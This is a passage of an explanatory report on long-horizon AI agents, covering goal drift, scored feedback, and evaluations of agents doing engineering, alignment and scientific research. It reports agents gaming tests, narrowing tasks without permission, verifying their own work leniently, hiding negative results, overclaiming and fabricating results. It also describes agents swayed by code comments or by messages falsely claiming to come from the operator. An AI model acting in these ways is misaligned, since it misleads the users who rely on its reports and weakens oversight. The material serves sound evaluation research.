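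GPT-5.1 resisted pressure, recovered from inherited drift and accepted the new instructions. An agent can therefore hold to its goal under pressure and still accept changes to it, at least when it is clear who is entitled to make them. In another test, the system prompt (the standing instructions, usually from the developer) said to maximise profit, and a later user message said to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models mostly followed the user. The researchers counted following the user as a failure, but in many settings an agent should accept the user's corrections.

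Agents also weigh instructions against values they learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, but comments in the code, which did not come from the user, gave reasons to keep the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. It hardly drifted when the rule was to put security first and the comments gave reasons to put speed first. Some developers would welcome this preference for security, but anyone able to edit the files could use the same method to turn an agent away from legitimate instructions.

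An agent that stores its rules separately still needs a way to tell who may change them. In Chen's tests, a message that falsely claimed to come from the operator, the company running the agent, led agents to break 17% of the stored rules. Labelling the rules as the operator's own only reduced this to 10%. Chen argues that a model can't reliably recognise a genuine correction if the only evidence of its origin is text that anyone could have written. The operator would need a separate channel for changing the rules.

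To handle goal changes that nobody has asked for, Wang and colleagues propose in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that an agent use separate processes for keeping to a goal and revising it. A fast process would compare each stretch of work with the current goal and correct small departures. A slower one would reconsider the goal itself, but only after repeated corrections had failed, and could ask a person. They argue that combining the two makes an agent either too rigid or liable to drift. They offer this as a design principle and have not tested it.

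The trading simulation avoids much of the difficulty because its agents never have a good reason of their own to change the goal. Agents doing research often do. The ridership agent might discover that the counters had broken and passenger numbers never fell. It would then be pointless to keep trying to explain the fall, but if the agent switched to a question it considered more promising without saying so, its user might not be able to tell whether it had drifted. The agent should report the finding and ask the user whether to change the question.

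## Why do agents do better when progress can be scored?

An agent that can score its work can try many versions and keep the best one. Developers can also use scores to train a model, by rewarding it for runs that succeed. The agent speeding up a program can keep whichever version runs fastest, and a developer could train the model on thousands of other slow programs. The agent studying bus ridership has neither advantage unless people grade its reports.

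### Many attempts, one submission

Suppose each version an agent tries has a 5% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others. After 50 versions, the chance that at least one works is 92%. An agent with a reliable test can then find and submit a working version, but an agent without one has to guess, and a random guess is right 5% of the time.

The difference is usually smaller in practice. Without a score, an agent can still choose better than at random by rereading its versions, and the versions are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake in each one. But a score still lets an agent that succeeds occasionally do so reliably, which is why Lifland treated the loss of best-of-K as a large part of the "feedback loops" gap.

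### One grade for a thousand steps

Reinforcement learning makes the actions in successful runs more likely. In the basic version, the change to the model's parameters θ after a run is proportional to

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ)

where R is the reward for the run, b is a baseline such as the average reward over several runs of the same task, and π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability that the model gives to action aₜ in context cₜ. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in θ that would raise that probability fastest. If a run does better than average, all its actions become more likely. The factor (R − b) is the same at every step, so a pointless search gets as much credit as the decision that solved the problem. Working out which steps deserve the credit is the credit assignment problem.

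A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when passing and failing are equally likely. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, the average falls to 0.08 bits. Even a full bit is very little feedback for 1,000 steps. When every run in a group fails, the reward R equals the baseline b for all of them and the model learns nothing. With eight runs per group and a 1% success rate, all eight fail 92% of the time.

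Training still works, because useful actions turn up more often in successful runs, and over enough runs this pattern can be told apart from luck. But the number of runs needed can be very large. Suppose an agent makes a certain decision in half of its runs. If the decision raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, about 100 runs are enough to see the difference, but if it raises the rate from 49% to 51%, it takes about 10,000. Most decisions in a 1,000-step run probably have effects as small as the second. A developer can run a test suite 10,000 times, but can't afford to pay experts to read 10,000 reports on bus ridership.

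### Rewards for steps and rewards from written criteria

*The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, reports the same pattern throughout the research it covers. A single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers create signals for individual steps. A developer can reward each stage that passes a test, or train a second model, called a process reward model, to judge every step. If that model flags step 30, where the ridership agent dropped a bus line, training can discourage that step without discouraging the others.

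Rewards for steps can encourage activity instead of progress. If the ridership agent earns a reward for every relevant paper it finds, it has a reason never to finish its literature review. A coding agent that earns a reward whenever a test passes could break and repair the same function repeatedly. Rewarding the change in the score prevents this, since breaking the function loses as much reward as repairing it gains. But training that counts only the next step's reward would discourage a rewrite that breaks the program for an hour and afterwards makes it twice as fast. A process reward model also makes mistakes, and the agent can learn to write steps that the model scores highly even though they are wrong.

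For work that no program can test, developers can write a list of criteria, often called a rubric, and have a language model grade each result against it. The criteria for the ridership report might be that it tests at least three explanations and says where the data came from. A weak report can still earn some of the marks, so the grade gives more information than a pass or fail. However, a report could meet both criteria while testing three unlikely explanations and ignoring the real one. The criteria cover only what their author thought of, and the grader may give a report a higher mark because it is written confidently.

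Chen and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on one set of step-by-step signals and evaluate them with another based on the same idea of progress, both sets may share a bias. An agent could then score higher on both without doing better work.

### Seven models on 36 engineering tasks

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents behave when they do have a reliable score. Seven models were given 36 research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program, training a small model and writing fast code for graphics processors. Each task came with a correct but deliberately poor starting version, a time budget of 2 to 12 hours, and a verifier that scored the result from 0 to 1 relative to the starting version and an expert's solution. Each model attempted every task three times in the same harness, Claude Code, for a total of 756 runs in June and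 July 2026.

| Model | Mean score | Mean of the best of three runs | Versions scored per run | First version's score as a share of the run's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 11.6 | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 16.0 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 10.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 5.2 | 53% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 5.4 | 58% |
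| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 4.9 | 64% |

The gap between the strongest and weakest model is 0.237 for the average run but only 0.122 for the best of three. The weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less reliably, so someone with a verifier can close part of the gap by running a weaker model three times and keeping the best result.

The models searched quite differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually started with a good version and tried only one or two more. It used 66 minutes per task on average, although agents were told to use the full time. GPT-5.5 took about as long but scored ten versions. It started with a weaker version and closed 47% of the gap between its first score and a perfect one, compared with 17% for Gemini. Their final scores were almost the same.

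Li and colleagues also tested how much an agent's experience of a task helped it. About halfway through a run, they erased everything the agent had learned except its current solution, then compared its next version with that of an agent that kept its notes. For six of the seven models, the agents with notes scored higher on average, by between 0.04 and 0.15. On the sorting task, GPT-5.5 without its notes returned immediately to a method it had already found to score badly. Notes could also do harm. A DeepSeek agent had tried a strong algorithm once, measured it as slow and rejected it. The copy without that memory tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original.

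Another DeepSeek agent spent several hours trying to raise a score that was mostly noise. It had to choose training examples that would make a small language model better at following instructions, and it tested each choice on 50 prompts. The untrained model passed 24 of them, and the model trained on the agent's second selection passed 26. The agent spent the next six rounds trying to match or beat that. With only 50 prompts, a score is typically off by about 7 percentage points. If an agent tests 15 equally good versions this way, the highest score will on average be 12 points too high. When the agent finally ran the full set of 541 prompts, it found that nearly all of its training had made the model worse. Its best result used eight examples and only matched the untrained model.

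This agent had a verifier, frequent results and a clear goal, but it still went off track because it used a noisy version of the score to save time. It could fix this by running the full test at any time. A shopkeeper who sees two more sales this week than last also has a noisy measure of progress, but has no larger test to run.

Optimising a score also rarely led agents to new ideas in these tasks. The researchers used a language model to classify the best solution for each model and task, then checked by hand those it had labelled novel. Of the 252 solutions, 111 combined several known techniques, only three took a new approach, and 16 scored well by exploiting a weakness in the test. The tasks reward speed and accuracy rather than originality, so these counts don't show that agents are incapable of new ideas.

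### How ten alignment failures became scorable

An alignment failure is model behavior that its developers did not want, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they believe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten of these failures. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each session, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then started a new session with a file of notes on what it had tried.

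The agents improved the score on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that on deception, their best method closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, while the best idea from human researchers closed 20%. The 28 researchers had an average of two and a half years in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They worked on seven of the ten failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

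The comparison shows how much a score can help, but it is weak evidence about whether humans or agents have better ideas. The human researchers submitted their proposals without seeing any results and could not revise them. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, which makes it somewhat too high, for the same reason that the DeepSeek agent's best selection looked better than it was. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference, since they scored about the same in 30 runs that began this way as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

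Much of the difficult work was already done before the agents began. People had defined each failure as a specific behaviour and built tests for it. To measure sycophancy, for example, a test can check whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user states a wrong belief. The researchers chose three to five tests for each failure, with different sources or formats, so that a method could not succeed by fitting just one. For each test, they calculated

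share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. They then took the geometric mean of the shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and nothing on a third therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had to guard against methods that raised the score in unhelpful ways. They disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, kept one test hidden from the agents, and had another model check the code for forbidden data. The agents' top methods did better than the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The methods the researchers then selected also worked on larger models and nearly always in Petri, a separate audit in which an AI system holds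 longer conversations with the model and looks for bad behaviour. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over.

In a further experiment, the researchers used a written criterion instead of a test, requiring methods to pass a language model's judgement of novelty. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from around 40 to around 65 out of 100, well above the human ideas, and the methods did at least as well on the scored tests. In the Petri audit, however, the more novel method did much better on one failure and worse on the other, so a high novelty rating did not reliably indicate a better method.

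Anthropic had reported a similar result in April 2026. Agents closed 97% of a performance gap on another research problem with a numerical score, at a cost of about $18,000. Both studies support using agents wherever people can build good measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some failures are too new to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. Testing a method against the second kind could take days instead of 30 minutes, so an agent would make far fewer attempts.

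### Mathematics, where the check is almost perfect

Mathematics has become one of the areas where AI is strongest, even though a single wrong step in a long proof can invalidate everything after it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 open problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The release includes full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

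About 45% of the manuscripts come with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026) explains that only the kernel has to be trustworthy, so the proof can come from an expert, a student or a language model. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how these checks also let strangers work together, since one mathematician can plan a proof and others can fill in the missing parts.

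The same division helps an agent on a long proof, because it can split the proof into smaller statements, called lemmas, and check each one as soon as it has a proof. An error inside a lemma then shows up within minutes, at the line where it occurs, instead of 500 steps later. Lean raises the agent's chance of noticing a logical error to practically 100%. The checks also help with credit assignment, because training can reward each lemma separately and the reward almost always matches whether the proof is valid.

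OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, which would have let a proof checker reject the faulty step before the other two built on it.

Lean is less helpful for planning. It shows whether a lemma is proved, but not whether the lemma is worth proving or how close a failed attempt came. It also doesn't detect mistakes in the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows zeros and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it will ever pass. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code covers another result in the paper, not the main theorem. For a few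 theorems, checking the statement is a large job. The definitions behind a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups take up around 5,600 lines.

The proof checker explains only part of these successes. More than half of the October manuscripts have no Lean code. In August, OpenAI had published solutions to ten other problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's statement that the model formalised each argument afterwards, so Lean confirmed arguments the model had already found. A model can also check a written proof to some extent by rereading it, because everything it needs is on the page. The ridership agent could not discover that the passenger counters were faulty by rereading its report.

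### Does skill from scored tasks spread to other work?

Some people expect skills learned on scored tasks to carry over to unscored ones, because they think the training teaches general habits, such as breaking up a problem, noticing contradictions and abandoning a bad approach. Those habits would be as useful to the ridership agent as to a programmer. Others doubt it because they think models mainly learn to try things and check the score, which doesn't help when a task has no score.

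Mathematics offers some support for the first view. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research problems whose solutions are long written proofs, and notes that these are hard to verify without experts. By August, a model was finding such proofs for major open problems before anyone had put them into Lean. If it learned to do this mostly on problems whose answers a program could check, the skill has already spread beyond the kind of work that was scored. However, a written proof is still either valid or not, and the problem is fixed in advance, while research on bus ridership has neither advantage.

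The experiments on alignment failures are also relevant, though they concern a model's behaviour, not its skill at research. The small models improved on a hidden test and in free-form audits after training against several different tests, but not after training against one. This suggests that improvement on scored tasks may carry over to other tasks if the training tasks are varied enough. However, the hidden tests measured the same failure as the training tests, so this is a smaller change of task than going from software to strategy. METR found similar growth rates on nine benchmarks that differ more from one another, but all nine are scored.

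*Beyond Final Scores* casts some doubt on whether lessons transfer even between scored tasks. Agents that received written lessons from one task usually did better on others of the same type, but two of the seven models got worse on more tasks than they improved on. One Claude agent spent six rounds applying a caching trick to inputs that hardly ever repeated. In another experiment, the researchers had a model improve an agent's harness using three tasks. The new harness raised scores by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on similar ones, but gave no clear gain on other types of task. Neither experiment retrained a model, so they show only that what works on one scored task often fails on another.

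The most direct evidence for the sceptics comes from research tasks that had no score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work for six days on two questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues expect training and practice on checkable tasks to bring fast progress on narrow problems, such as making AI systems more efficient, but not broad progress in research. METR's agents likewise did well on engineering tasks and badly at designing new evaluations.

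These results show that agents are much weaker at unscored work, but they might have done even worse without their training on scored tasks, so a good deal of transfer is still possible. To measure the effect, a developer could take two copies of one model, train only one of them further on scored tasks, and have experts grade open-ended work from both without knowing which copy produced it. The sceptics' case would be strong if the extra training raised scores on code and mathematics but the experts saw no difference in the open-ended work.

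## Can agents carry out open-ended research on their own?

The agents in the six-day research runs mentioned above handled the engineering well but failed at the research itself. A team led from Princeton University published those results in July 2026, and larger tests on scientific problems have since found many of the same failures, including in newer models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, works on it without seeing that paper, and writes its own paper for the original authors to grade. A scored task would leave out much of what makes research hard, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question. Peer review can judge open-ended work, but it is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two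 committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

### Two questions and six days

The first question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the "personas" of language models, which are stable patterns of behaviour such as formality or caution. Developers can change a model's persona by training it further on a small set of texts, which alters its weights (the numbers that determine its output). The agent had to find out whether such changes work like coordinates, so that researchers can measure traits separately and combine them.

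The second question came from the University of Toronto. TabPFN is a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and it can become less accurate without warning when new records differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when changes in the data are harmful but not when they are harmless, without knowing the correct answers for the new records.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the harness from the deleted-inbox incident. Each had $3,000 for model use, additional credit for graphics processors, its own computer and open web access. The agents could delegate work to sub-agents, which are separate copies of the model with their own context. One sub-agent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer,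 the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink.

People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the harness, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers because they were very hard to follow. None of these interventions was meant to steer the research.

The persona paper scored 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the TabPFN paper scored 1, a "Strong Reject". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. The agent instead recommended an alarm that closely resembled published methods. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its methods "bizarre, and hard to understand", though he gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality.

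### Five failures in the logs

The first failure was poor judgement about what counts as convincing evidence. The persona agent chose five traits by hand and measured each mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. But it had trained the model on texts full of such words, so a high count might only mean that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The agent had also planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it dropped two of them after five hours, when the first had produced some basic positive results.

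Both agents also responded to criticism by adding caveats when they needed to change their approach. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". Its AI referee raised much the same objection as Nguyen later did, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove that nothing would work. The agent narrowed its claims and added qualifications but did not look for a better detector. This was partly because the AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Both agents also relied too heavily on the most lenient review tool, the Stanford reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

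A researcher whose approach fails can backtrack, abandoning it and returning to an earlier choice. The agents did this for single experiments but never for the whole project. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first 14 hours, mostly after small tests. It spent its remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It routinely used sub-agents for other work, so it could have asked one with a clean context to look for a seventh approach. The assignment may have discouraged backtracking, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

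The agents left much of their budget unused. The persona agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time and had been told to use what remained. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing are poor at estimating how much an agent can do in an hour.

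Finally, both agents ignored explicit instructions. Their papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which was grounds for NeurIPS to reject them without review. One agent never used its paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool it had. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the lapses to compaction. This fits the earlier finding that summaries lose instructions about how to work more often than instructions about what to produce.

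### What the agents did well

The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of hours of experiments on graphics processors and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Before the runs, most of the surveyed co-authors expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen.

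Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Africa was also interested in a minor result from the persona agent. Training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it behave badly much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

The agents were mostly honest about their results. Sub-agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught each case before it reached the final paper. A repeat of the TabPFN experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the agent's negative finding. The reversal would have made a more exciting paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

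### How much can two papers show?

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail at such questions. If an agent could produce an acceptable paper 30% of the time, a study like this one would still see both papers fail about half the time. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve co-authors beforehand how likely an agent was to earn at least a weak accept. The median forecast was 30%, and individual forecasts ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

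The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa also commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's work, though he said he would leave this out of a formal review. However, most of the objections are specific enough for another expert to check, and the AI referee raised many of them without knowing the original papers. The AI referee's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it never accepted any draft and might reject good papers too. A stronger test would have mixed the agents' papers with human drafts and hidden who wrote each one. Nobody tested what a human researcher could do in the same six days, and the original authors had worked for months.

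To test whether the OpenClaw harness had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on trying out hypotheses, so little was left when the agent began to test a solution at scale. It did find a real data set in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it again reported a negative result with no new method. The failures are therefore not limited to one harness, though a harness designed for research might still prevent some of them.

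The core team has publicly argued that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to happen soon. That view could affect which papers a team chooses, how it sets up the agents and what it notices in the logs. Kirgis and colleagues discuss this openly. They also released the reviews and logs, except for the material on one paper that was still unpublished, so that others can check their reading. Their conclusion would be much stronger if a team that expected the agents to succeed ran the same kind of test and got the same result.

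### Too few ideas, or stuck on the first ones?

The co-authors disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity. Others think they reasoned badly or suffered from "epistemic lock-in", meaning they settled on a belief early and could no longer make good use of evidence against it.

The reviewers liked the agents' opening ideas, which counts somewhat in favour of lock-in because it shows that the agents could generate hypotheses at the start. But proposing an obvious first approach is easier than finding another after six have failed, so the agents may instead have run out of ideas. One test would be to give a fresh agent the question and a list of the failed experiments, without the earlier agent's conclusions. If the fresh agent found a promising new approach, the first agent was probably locked in; otherwise, it had more likely run out of ideas.

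Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used Transect, software that labels each step of a long run by activity, to examine how the older Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort in another run on the TabPFN question. Of the main agent's 580 outputs, the software labelled only two as forming hypotheses, and both developed the theory of a detector the agent had already proposed. Reviewing and writing up the agent's paper accounted for about three quarters of the newly processed text. Coming up with solutions accounted for about 22,000 tokens out of 14.5 million.

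The agent's reference list was also less reliable than the human paper's. Pilditch and colleagues could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46 references in three public registries, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper. The unconfirmed references may still be real, but someone would have to check each one.

Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the labels, choosing one main activity for each output, so it could have missed ideas that came up while the agent was doing something else. Its five passes all agreed on 82% of outputs, but nobody compared the labels with human ones. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the shadow evaluations, so this is not an independent replication. Still, the gap between ideas and polishing is too large for moderate labelling errors to close. The gap fits either explanation, because an agent that is locked in has no reason to look for more hypotheses.

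### Open problems from national laboratories

In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to guess what their reviewers would find convincing. The larger benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed much of that uncertainty by telling agents in advance what each project had to achieve. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, set these conditions and proposed the projects, which were 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields from quantum computing to plasma physics.

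Nine agents attempted every problem. They had no time limit, and for six of the problems they had eight powerful graphics processors. Whenever an agent stopped, the harness restarted it with a prompt to check its work. This continued until the agent judged its work complete, for up to five rounds. None of the 135 submissions was valid, which required being honest, containing all the required files and meeting the scientist's conditions for success.

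| Agent | Passed the integrity check | Scientist's requirements met, on average | Missed a scientific target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 84% | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 80% | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 71% | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 67% | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 60% | 9 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 15 | 53% | 11 of 15 |
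| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 15 | 52% | 11 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 15 | 44% | 10 of 15 |

The score of zero understates the quality of the work, because a single missed item makes a submission invalid. With 20 independent requirements, an agent that met each one 84% of the time would meet them all in only 3% of its submissions. Many of the missed items were records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra met the conditions for scientific success on 4 of the 15 problems. But 83 submissions missed at least one of the scientific targets, so missing records don't explain all the failures.

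The integrity figures depend partly on which model does the grading. GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of them using another company's model. The second model passed twice as many but ranked the groups of agents from different developers in the same order. This is some reassurance that GPT-6 Astra did not simply favour its own developer.

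Agents that fail the integrity check also haven't usually invented their results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. This may be why Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on every problem here, even though the shadow evaluations found little dishonesty in it. Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that an agent had hidden or misrepresented to support a better story, while the integrity check also counts careless mismatches between a paper and its code.

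### Lenient checks and narrower tasks

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to find out why agents with so much time and guidance still fell short. In 58 of them, they found lenient self-verification, in which an agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments left out one of the settings. It then built a completion checker from the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, though four planned experiments had never started. Each later review relied on the same checker, so further rounds did not help.

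Agents backtracked too little in 34 of the runs. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to improve a model of how atoms interact. After many attempts, it acknowledged that its method needed more data than the target allowed and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials. It then centered its paper on these shortcomings and checked that its records were complete. A negative result can be worth reporting, but the assignment was to reach the target, and no deadline forced the agent to stop.

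In 21 runs, the agent narrowed the task without permission, by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or pursuing a smaller objective. For example, the bus ridership agent might be asked to compare all 40 lines in the city but compare only the five with the cleanest data. The lines that lost passengers may be among the other 35, so the comparison may not answer the user's question, even if the analysis is sound and there are good reasons to leave those lines out. Researchers often narrow projects, but it is a problem when an agent does so without permission and then reports the task as done.

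Lee and colleagues compared an agent's runs on different problems and found that longer runs did not meet noticeably more of the requirements. Harder problems may take longer, though, which could hide a benefit from the extra time.

### Finding the flaw and reporting the result anyway

The largest collection of failures comes from AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task once, giving 800 runs. Seventy of the tasks were open-ended, and the other 30 had a measurable target. Experts read a sample of the runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns, and an AI judge then looked for these patterns in every run, using the code, data and logs as well as the final report. On average it found about 16 per run. Some of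 the commonest were:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found a critical flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| Overclaimed, or hid negative results | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that its method did not support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that its code did not carry out | 72.1% |
| Took a shortcut, such as a test that could hardly fail | 69.0% |
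| Replaced the measure the task required with an easier one | 68.1% |

One agent had to test whether a simple, interpretable model could predict a building's heating and cooling needs as well as a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, so beating it meant very little. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network, or comparing both models with a basic forecast, would have taken little work. The agent did neither, and still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

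Another agent, working on six related problems, correctly identified the one that was lowering its average score. It tried once to improve that score and failed, then spent the rest of its budget on a problem where it already did better than the published result. It did not persist with the hard problem even though the task had a clear score that showed where it was doing badly.

Fabrication varied much more between systems than most other failures did. Invented results appeared in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max. Invented sources and other made-up evidence appeared in between 13 runs (GLM-5.2) and 61 (GPT-5 mini). Claims that went beyond the evidence were about equally common in all eight systems, so an agent that rarely makes things up can still be unreliable.

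The percentages are approximate. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge's agreement with human experts was 0.75 out of a possible 1, and Fei and colleagues don't report its accuracy for each pattern. Fixed limits on time and text may also have made some systems stop early. But even if the judge were wrong about a third of the cases in the first row, more than half of the runs would still contain a known, uncorrected flaw.

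### Have agents succeeded anywhere?

Several systems have produced papers that passed some form of review. Kirgis and colleagues list two from 2025. The AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Zochi, from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at a major language-technology conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript. More recently, a main conference on artificial life accepted a paper made with *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), but the paper's human authors had checked and edited it thoroughly and describe the system as a tool. These are achievements, but one acceptance gives little idea of how often a system would produce good research on its own.

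*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes every run of its final system, which avoids selective reporting. An agent using GPT-6.1 Sol received only a broad area: societal problems it could study with open data. It chose its own question, did the research on a laptop and revised its paper after another model reran the analysis. All five runs produced a finished paper without research advice from a person. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop, but no human expert graded them.

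The development runs suggest that the agents could turn a broad area into a specific question, but that their choice of area depended heavily on a sentence or two from a person. When the instructions asked for computer science, 7 of the 15 candidate questions in one run were about compression, storage or caching. The agent seemed to take these topics from the limits on its own disk space and computing time. After Fujimura added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates were on that subject.

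*ScientistTwo* (2026) makes a more ambitious claim, reporting papers that score higher than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences. Those scores came from AI reviewers, including the Stanford tool that had recommended accepting early drafts in the shadow evaluations. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes tests in which AI reviewers gave fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance, and others in which rewording alone changed the score. High scores from such reviewers are therefore weak evidence of good research until experts confirm them.

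In biology, Google's AI co-scientist has had more convincing success. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the system worked out a mechanism that had taken scientists about a decade to understand, and identified drug candidates that showed promise in a laboratory model of liver disease. But scientists set the research goals, so this is better evidence that AI can contribute valuable hypotheses than that it can run a project.

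Newer models also do well at some kinds of discovery that have a definite answer. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in which agents are not told what form the answer takes, GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. No other agent solved more than 24. Two weaker agents used nearly as much of their budgets as GPT-6 Astra but solved about a third as many problems, so using the whole budget is not enough by itself. The recent results in mathematics are even more impressive, but those problems were also chosen before the agents began.

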